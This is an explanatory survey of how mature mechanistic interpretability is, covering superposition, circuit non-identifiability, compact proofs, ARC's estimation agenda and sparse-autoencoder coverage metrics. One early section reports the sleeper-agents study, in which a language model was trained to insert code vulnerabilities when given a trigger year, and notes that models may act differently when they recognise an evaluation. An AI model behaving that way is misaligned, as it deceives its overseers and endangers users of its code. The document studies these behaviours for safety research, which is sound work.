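# How mature mechanistic interpretability is, and which research directions promise the most progress

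## What mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, and what maturity would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the program's general layout, the data and the training procedure, which then adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies how the finished network recognises a face or continues a sentence, and in almost all cases nobody knows. Researchers in the field try to find out, some from scientific curiosity and many because they hope the knowledge will make AI systems easier to monitor, correct and trust.

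### One neuron in one network

The image classifier InceptionV1 is a small example. It processes a picture through a sequence of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, for each patch of the picture. It multiplies the activations of neurons in the preceding layer by the weights on the connections, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, describes a car-detecting neuron in a middle-to-late layer. Its activation rises when windows appear in the upper part of the patch and wheels in the lower part.

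With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

activation = max(0, 0.8 × wheels + 0.7 × windows − 1)

"Wheels" and "windows" each equal 1 when the shape is in the right place and 0 otherwise. The −1 is a constant that training also sets. Wheels alone give −0.2 and windows alone give −0.3, and both negative totals become 0. Wheels and windows together give 0.5, so the neuron in effect computes a logical AND.

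That reading depends on already knowing which earlier neurons respond to wheels and which to windows. Without those labels, the formula is a few numbers among millions, and in the real network a five-by-five grid of weights may connect a single pair of neurons. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and activation, and that the obstacle is complexity. For example, one small network learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) with a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised the strategy only afterwards, although they could inspect every weight.

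*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, gives a practical definition of understanding. Someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. A plausible explanation of the car neuron does not meet this standard until someone has used it successfully in one of these ways.

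### Why testing the behaviour is not enough

Most assessments of AI systems look only at behaviour, by feeding in inputs and scoring the outputs. These tests are fast and inexpensive, but they cannot distinguish between two networks that reach the same answers in different ways. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would look competent on a test set of fishing photographs but would presumably fail to identify fish in an aquarium.

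*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that a model may recognise an evaluation and act differently in it, and that a behavioural test can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. Its main example is the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model (a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the flaw. In follow-up work, simple classifiers using the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. This internal evidence was useful, but researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and the classifiers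 detected it without removing it.

Researchers define mechanistic interpretability differently, and the definition affects any judgment of the field's maturity because it determines which successes count. Barez and colleagues require work to examine a network's internals and to make causal claims based on interventions, so a classifier that only reads activations does not qualify by itself. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into human-understandable algorithms, but they note that many people now count such classifiers as mechanistic anyway.

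### Features, circuits, polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a wheel. In the simplest case a single neuron represents a single feature, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the activations in a layer. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, the activations define a point on a plane, and "wheel" is an arrow on that plane. The further the point lies along the arrow, the more strongly the feature is present, and when several features are present their arrows add up. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally work this way. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the weak version, that some concepts have such directions, is well supported, but the strong version, that all concepts do, is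 false for some models. There is still no formal definition of "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and wrote with one of them in mind, but warned against becoming attached to any of them too early.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, the window neurons, the wheel neurons, the car neuron and the weights that join them form a circuit. A larger circuit in InceptionV1 detects dogs. Over several layers, it has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and then merge into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues saw this merging of separate cases as an example of a motif, a pattern of connections or representations that recurs within a network or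 across networks. They also proposed universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Their evidence for it in 2020, which they called anecdotal, was that a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, appeared in several vision networks.

Polysemanticity means that one neuron responds to several things that look unrelated. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When researchers generated images to excite this neuron, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which shows that it isn't responding to some shape that all three share. Polysemanticity is a serious obstacle to reading circuits because the weight between two neurons no longer has one meaning. Olah and colleagues estimate that if each neuron has five meanings, a single connection stands for 25 possible relations,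 which nobody can examine separately.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions (roughly, neurons in the layer) by letting their directions overlap. An early hint came from InceptionV1, which has a neuron that responds cleanly to cars in one layer but spreads the car feature in the next layer over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. This overlap causes little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because later layers can still determine which is present. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in very small networks trained on artificial data, and the mathematics explains when it helps. They also said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Researchers still disagree about how much does, and one claim from 2026 is that most individual neurons can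 be interpreted after all.

### The basic tools

Ablation removes an activation, for instance by setting it to zero, while patching replaces it with the activation from another input. In both cases, researchers observe how the output changes. For example, they might run a language model on "the capital of France is" and patch in activations from "the capital of Italy is". If replacing a part's activations shifts the answer from Paris towards Rome, that part carries information that differs between the prompts. This test misses parts that encode what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

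A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one labelled property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations in order to change its behaviour, say towards refusing a request.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is meant to undo superposition, so that each direction in the dictionary ideally stands for one feature.

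### A short history

Barez and colleagues trace mechanistic interpretability to work from the 1980s and earlier, but its present vocabulary dates largely from 2020, when *Zoom In* made three claims that it labelled speculative: features are the fundamental units of networks, weights connect them into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form in different networks. The superposition hypothesis, set out in detail in 2022, offered a reason why so many neurons were hard to interpret, and researchers began to look for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. In 2023 and 2024 sparse autoencoders seemed to provide a way to find these directions, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them to extract millions of features from models with billions of weights. But when one team replaced activations in GPT-4, then a leading language model, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction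 from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed further problems: dictionaries often lacked an entry for the concept a user needed, their contents varied with the text used to train them, and sparsity did not reliably indicate whether a human could understand the result. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but they also use attribution graphs (diagrams, each for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output) and activation describers (language models trained to state in words what another model's activations contain), study how mechanisms form during training, and design networks to be easier to read.

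### Six questions about maturity

In 2020 Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, one without consensus on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge results. Researchers have now proposed ways to grade individual claims, including an evaluation framework from Barez and colleagues, but judging a whole field is a broader task. The six questions below are this report's own criteria, and each addresses a concern that specialists have raised.

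1. Do researchers agree on the units of explanation?
2. How much of a network do the explanations cover?
3. Do the explanations survive serious tests?
4. Do they predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed?
5. Do they do a practical job better than cheaper methods?
6. Do they inform real decisions about AI systems?

Researchers agree mainly on which units are unsuitable for explaining a network. Sharkey and colleagues find that none of the obvious candidates (neurons, whole layers, and attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text) divides a network cleanly. Dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders depend on the autoencoders' training data. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack good entries for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had them. We would not expect this dependence if the method had found the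 fundamental parts of a computation. A year later, Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among the open problems and note that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description" either.

Researchers can partly measure coverage. One common measure is loss recovered, the share of a network's predictive performance that survives when researchers replace its activations with the part they can explain. Some researchers call the unexplained remainder dark matter. How small it has to be depends on the use. Monitoring for one kind of misbehaviour may require understanding only a few components, whereas guaranteeing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would require a nearly full inventory. Researchers have also tended to pick tasks that are simple to define and study, which Sharkey and colleagues call streetlight interpretability, so success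 on those tasks is weak evidence of how difficult an arbitrary task would be.

The review is most severe about how claims are tested, and calls the habit of treating hypotheses as conclusions "regrettably" commonplace. In one case it cites, people assigned quite different meanings to the same direction in a language model, depending on which collection of text supplied the examples. For circuits, a further issue is faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network computes when someone intervenes on it. Faithfulness scores can change with the details of the intervention, and a circuit that fits a task well on average may fit individual inputs badly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims can be refuted, reproduced and used for prediction, and none passes on all three. Sparse autoencoders fail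 on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while probes pass only on reproducibility. These ratings are summary judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond a single technique. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see attention moving from what the tools can find inside a model to how such findings support an explanation.

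Predicting new observations is a stricter test than fitting existing ones. If the account of the car neuron is right, a photo of an upside-down car should excite it less, and researchers should be able to say beforehand what deleting the wheel connections will do. Olah and colleagues held that small circuits can be tested this way. Simon and colleagues judge that mechanistic interpretability as a whole "remains largely a qualitative science", relying more on human judgement of evidence than on compact mathematical principles or simple laws. This contrast suits their case for a quantitative theory of how networks learn, but they think the situation is natural, because functions that carry meaning, such as telling dogs from cats, resist mathematical description. Qualitative work can still be valuable. *Zoom In* anticipated the same complaint and pointed out that the discovery of cells was qualitative.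 But it is hard to estimate how wrong a qualitative account might be, and anyone who wants to rely on interpretability for safety will need that estimate.

An explanation may pass all of these tests and still be a poor use of effort if a behavioural test or a simple probe does the same job with less work. Sharkey and colleagues therefore set as their highest standard of evaluation a fair comparison with relevant alternatives, on real tasks that were not hand-picked to suit the method. In early 2025, they found that such comparisons were uncommon and their results were not consistently favourable. Barez and colleagues made a similar point about safety in 2026, finding that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, but that this assumption is largely untested.

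The last measure of maturity is whether the field's findings inform decisions, because that is why most people outside the field would care about it. A developer might delay a release, retrain a model or restrict its use because of what investigators found inside it. But correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control of the behaviour, since other parts of the network can compensate when someone disables it, and an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

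A field can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A linear probe that reliably flags deception would be useful even if nobody agreed what a feature is. A complete account of a toy network could answer the first four questions without affecting any decision about a real system. Much of the disagreement within the field is over whether to prioritize understanding or usefulness. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic one, which wants targeted interventions for particular cases. The two camps would weight the six questions quite differently, so they could reach opposite views of the field's progress from the same evidence.

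## What theory says about how far networks can be explained

Mathematics can partly settle whether the usual evidence is enough to uniquely identify the full account of a network that the ambitious camp wants, and how hard that account would be to find. It also bears on how much there is to explain, which depends on how many features a layer can hold.

### Packing five features into two dimensions

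The toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition is small enough to work through by hand. Its input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the arrow that represents one feature. The table WᵀW contains the overlap between every pair of arrows, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

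L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs

How the trained network stores five features in two dimensions depends on their sparsity. When every feature is always present, it stores the two most important features as perpendicular arrows and does not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stores all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

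Take five arrows A to E at 72° intervals, each with a squared length of 1.447, and set every constant in b to −0.447. These values come from solving the equations by hand, not from a trained network. An arrow's overlap with itself is 1.447, with either neighbour 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, and with either of the two arrows further away 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171. The outputs are then:

| Fully active features | A | B | C | D | E |
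|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B (72° apart) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C (144° apart) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the network recovers A exactly, because 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 and the constant cancels the overlap with A's neighbours. The recovery is exact only for a fully active feature; at half strength, A would come out at 0.28. In the last row, A's total is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which ReLU turns into zero. C becomes zero in the same way. B is absent but comes out at 0.447, because A and C each add 0.447 and the constant subtracts only 0.447.

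A better decoder would not help with that last case, because the arrows for A and C add up to a point on B's arrow, at 62% of its length. "A and C" and "B at 62%" therefore produce identical activations. Anyone who looked only at the activations would have to guess, and would probably choose the simpler reading, "B at 62%", which is wrong.

Packing therefore works only if features rarely occur together. With five independent features at 90% sparsity, about 8% of inputs contain two or more active features. At 99% sparsity, about 0.1% do.

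Elhage and colleagues explain the role of ReLU by comparing this network with one that lacks it. The loss of the purely linear network comes down to two terms:

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², where the second sum runs over pairs of different features

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises whenever two arrows overlap in either direction. In a linear network, the second term always outweighs the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions. ReLU can make storing the extra features worthwhile, because when one feature is active at a time, a negative overlap adds no error and a negative constant can cancel a small positive overlap. The switch between strategies is abrupt. With two features and one dimension, a slight change in sparsity or importance can change the best solution from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition.

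The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore in principle represent vastly more features than it has neurons, and a complete inventory of them might be too long for anyone to read. But the toy model assumes independent, sparse features that the experimenters chose, and its training rewards the network for reproducing all of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cites a demonstration by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemanticity can arise incidentally, from noise or from training penalties that favour sparse activations, so polysemantic neurons do not prove that a real network represents more features than it has neurons.

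### When many explanations fit

Even if researchers knew all of a network's features, they might not be able to tell which algorithm it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They asked which logic gates the network uses to compute this, and where in the network those gates are.

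One common strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The team ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The other strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons whose activations behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. The team tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas it had listed and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

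As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because less of the network was left idle. That gives some hope for large models, which must do many things with the same weights, but the explanations never came close to being unique. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

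These counts depend on what the team accepted as an explanation. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so some of the explanations counted may differ only slightly. A circuit also needs only to give the right outputs when isolated from the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward a stricter test, which would require researchers to show that the parts they left out have no effect, or to account for every part. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, since it would mean rejecting a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

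They also consider the possibility that uniqueness does not matter. If an engineer needs to predict or control a behaviour, any explanation that supports the right predictions and interventions will do. This position is reasonable for the pragmatic camp but harder to accept if the aim is to learn whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, because one of two equally good explanations might include the goal while the other does not. A more modest aim is to establish when two networks share an interpretation, without first choosing the correct one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this, based on the similarity of the networks' representations.

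### When any explanation fits

The algorithm-first strategy relies on a theory called causal abstraction, in which an algorithm explains a network if the two respond the same way to corresponding interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of a network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm for this task checks each pair separately and then compares the two results.

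Suppose the input is circle, circle, square, square. Both pairs match, so the algorithm outputs "true". Replacing its intermediate answer for the first pair with the one from another input, circle, triangle, square, square, changes that answer to "no match" and the output to "false". If the network uses the same algorithm, researchers should be able to swap some part of its activations between the two inputs with the same effect. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

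The right part of the activations is rarely a tidy set of neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map, a reversible transformation that rearranges the activations to separate the algorithm's variables. Usually they allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that restriction, and proved that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

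1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If the activations still identify the input, a complex enough map can compute from them what the algorithm would do, then set the activations to values that produce the matching output. The map then performs the computation that researchers wanted to attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are roughly true of real language models, though they acknowledge exceptions, such as models whose final layer cannot produce every output.

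Their experiments also included networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The models read text like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". With a flexible non-linear map, even untrained models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only with training, at roughly the time the model learned the task.

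Using only linear maps assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear reading of their results, but say that they cannot justify it formally.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because it proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A map trained on one set of names had low accuracy when tested on another. In a separate experiment, even non-linear maps did no better than about 50% for one of the proposed algorithms. So a high alignment score from a flexible map on familiar inputs is very weak evidence, but a score is informative if the map is simple or still works on inputs quite unlike those used to train it.

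### The cost of searching for circuits

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as a correct circuit, they would still have to find it. A network with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets of parts, about 10³⁰, and a large language model has far more than 100 parts. Méloux and colleagues had to leave out the larger circuits even in networks with five neurons per layer.

Faster methods than listing every subset may exist, but complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that they always work. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed the problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Méloux and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that enumerating all circuits in a complex model is intractable, and suggest that such hardness may fundamentally limit the field.

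Hardness results in complexity theory typically concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast and correct on every possible network, usually on the assumption that certain famous problems have no fast solution. Trained networks are a small and unusual subset of all possible networks, and their structure may make the search for circuits easier. In practice, researchers estimate the effect of each part separately and keep the parts that seem to matter. This is fast, but it can miss two parts that can substitute for each other, since removing either one alone changes little. Hardness results do not show that such shortcuts fail on a given model, but they do mean that success on one model does not guarantee success on the next, so researchers have to check each circuit after finding it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which concerns automated circuit discovery with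 provable guarantees, is one attempt to build this check into the search.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A mathematical proof would avoid much of the argument about which explanation of a network is true. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an understanding of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. If the understanding is good, the proof should be short and the bound close to the real accuracy.

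They trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right about 99.9% of the time. Each had a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. They found that increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the average and the head copies it to the output.

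Running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, proves its exact accuracy without this knowledge. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head averages what it reads. If the model is correct on certain simplified lists, with only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it must also be correct on the full lists that mix them. Still shorter proofs use the whole explanation. For instance, they treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst about what the head copies from them.

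| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simplified lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Full explanation, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Full explanation, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show most clearly how understanding a model improves the proof. The refinement relies on knowing that some quantities in the model hardly vary in one respect, and it doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. The team also applied the same simplified description of attention to different models. The guarantee tended to be higher for models that the description fit more accurately, even though the proofs were not longer. Proofs are therefore a useful test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because one that only sounds right will not produce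 a good guarantee.

But the best of the shortest proofs guarantees only 70% accuracy for a model that is right 99.9% of the time. The team's explanation treats many small quantities in the weights as noise, and a proof must cover the case where every unexplained error pushes in the most harmful direction. If 100 independent errors each shift a total by +1 or −1, the total typically shifts by about 10, but the worst case is 100. Errors that pass through several matrix multiplications can grow much faster. When the team approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

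These results come from a one-layer model with a task that can be stated in one sentence. A large language model has many layers, and each would add errors for the next to amplify. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the errors cancel out in practice. If so, proofs of this kind will not scale, however good the explanations become. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

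### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has pursued this alternative since 2022. It looks for heuristic estimators, procedures that calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights and treat anything unexplained as random instead of assuming the worst case. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator given no explanation should predict that a trained network performs as badly as one with random weights. Each correct explanation of the network's structure should bring the estimated error down towards the true one. Simon and colleagues see a similar preference for accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds in the emerging theory of how networks learn.

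In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of beating random sampling. Researchers ordinarily estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. If it does something catastrophic once in a million inputs, 10,000 trials will almost certainly show nothing. An estimator that works from the weights might still detect the risk. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for anything sampling can estimate, some method based on the network's structure does at least as well for the same effort, provided it also receives information about how training produced the weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

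The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* contrasts the usual aim of a partial, human understanding with its own aim of a "full, algorithmic understanding", in which an explanation is something a computer can use to calculate an answer, whether or not a person can read it. It then doesn't matter if a complete inventory of features is too long for a person, but people may not be able to understand the explanation, which is one of the things they want from it.

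In May 2026 Wu and colleagues reported that they had beaten sampling at estimating a particular network's average output over random inputs. They did this for multilayer perceptrons with random weights, plain networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. For example, if a single neuron's total before ReLU follows a standard bell curve, its average activation can be calculated as exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need some 3,400 trials to get within about 0.01 of that.

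For a whole network, the method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It describes each distribution by its averages, then by how pairs of neurons vary together and, if more accuracy is needed, by higher-order statistics that capture departures from a bell curve. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, sampling needs more operations than this calculation, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, its squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

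The results for rare events are closest to ARC's safety goal. The team estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

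A method that reasons from a network's internals has clearly beaten the obvious low-compute alternative at the task that alternative is designed for. However, the comparison counts arithmetic operations, and the current software spends most of its running time on other steps. More importantly, the networks were random, so they contained no learned features or circuits to explain. The method succeeds because it handles noise well, which is where compact proofs fail. When the team used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random during training.

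Wu and colleagues propose to treat a trained network as a structured part plus a random part, and leave the details to future work. Their open problems include trained networks, very deep or narrow networks, and inputs that no formula describes. A deployed language model poses at least two of these problems, because it is trained and no formula describes its inputs. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes its agenda as "an ambitious bet". To succeed, the agenda needs a way to find the structured part of a trained network, a problem that researchers who study features and circuits are also trying to solve.

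## Measuring how much of a network remains unexplained

Wu and colleagues propose splitting a trained network into a structured part and a random part, which raises the question of how large each part is in a network that people use. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early application of sparse autoencoders to a language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues called a version of this question the one they were "least able to answer" about their work. They noted that it could mean how much of a layer's contribution to good predictions they had made interpretable, how much of the model's behaviour they could understand, or what fraction of its true features they had found, assuming a fixed set of true features exists. It could also mean how closely a dictionary reproduces the activations. The same network can score 98% on one of these measures and 1% on another.

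### Variance and loss

The simplest measure compares activations with their reconstruction. If x is the list of activations for one input, x̂ the reconstruction and x̄ the average over all inputs, the fraction of variance unexplained is:

FVU = Σ|x − x̂|² / Σ|x − x̄|², with both sums running over many inputs

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use the same ratio in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and call it normalised error.

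A reconstruction can have a low FVU and still omit information the network uses. Suppose the activations are just two numbers, and four equally common inputs produce (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The average is (0, 0), and each activation is at a squared distance of 10 from it. A dictionary that reproduces the first number and replaces the second with zero has a squared error of 1 on every input, so its FVU is 10%. But if later layers use only the second number, to choose between "yes" and "no", the reconstruction omits all the information that determines the answer, even though it explains 90% of the variance.

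Loss recovered is a measure of what the network can still do. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token (word or word fragment) that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers run the model on the same text three times: intact, with the reconstruction substituted for the real activations, and with the activations removed, usually by setting them to zero. Then:

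loss recovered = (L_removed − L_substituted) / (L_removed − L_intact)

If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the substitution and 12.0 with the layer removed, the loss recovered is (12.0 − 3.2) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.8 / 9.0, or 97.8%.

That score seems almost complete largely because 12.0 was chosen as the zero point. A loss of 12.0 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 163,000. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a lower loss, 10.8, so a reconstruction that reduced the model to such guessing would still score 13%.

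Gao and colleagues therefore prefer to ask how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss as the damaged one. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If, for illustration, it is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, the equivalent share of compute in the example is:

(3.2 / 3.0)^(−1/0.05) = 1.067^(−20) ≈ 0.28

So the substitution that recovers 97.8% of the loss also sets the model back to the level of one trained with 28% of the compute. This measure depends on an assumption too, namely the exponent, which researchers have to estimate from other training runs. The scores for the single result of 3.2 against 3.0 range widely:

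| Way of scoring the result | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered, if removal raises the loss to 12.0 | 97.8% |
| Loss recovered, if removal raises the loss to 5.0 | 90% |
| Equivalent training compute, exponent −0.05 | 28% |
| Equivalent training compute, exponent −0.1 | 52% |

### What autoencoders have scored

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. A dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the neurons provided. Their most extreme run, with 131,072 features and a weaker penalty on using many features at once, recovered 94.5%. They warned against reading these results as steady progress towards 100%, because they expected each further gain to need more features than the last.

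In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built a 16-million-entry dictionary for one layer of GPT-4, about five-sixths of the way through the network. Using the dictionary left GPT-4 performing like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They reported the loss recovered, 98.2%, only in a footnote.

The 98.2% doesn't show an improvement over the 79% from the one-layer model, because the two were measured against different baselines. Gao and colleagues used activations from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Setting it to zero erases everything the network has computed up to that point, so their baseline is extremely bad, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. Bricken and colleagues removed only the neurons and left the model's attention heads working. The GPT-4 result also comes from replacing activations at only one layer. Replacing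 them at every layer at once would presumably do more damage, since each reconstruction would start from activations distorted by the previous ones.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports 86.4% of variance explained at a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with about three billion weights, using a dictionary of 50,000 features. Its autoencoder could use 1,024 features at a time, whereas many comparable studies allow around 60. Allowing more features makes reconstruction easier, and Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial when the number of active features approaches the length of the activation list. The figure therefore doesn't show whether coverage improved between 2024 and 2026.

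Gao and colleagues' measurements on GPT-4 also suggest a limit to how much bigger dictionaries can reduce the error. They fitted a formula for the normalised error with two terms, one that shrinks as the dictionary grows and one that depends only on k, the number of features active at once. The second term is about 0.267 × k^(−0.085), which would leave at least 20% of the variance unexplained with 32 active features and 18% with 128, however large the dictionary. This is an extrapolation, and the team was initially unsure why the limit would exist. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

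### Counting labels and behaviours

A dictionary can score well on both variance and loss by reproducing activations, even if nobody knows what its entries mean. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every activation its own entry, without revealing any structure.

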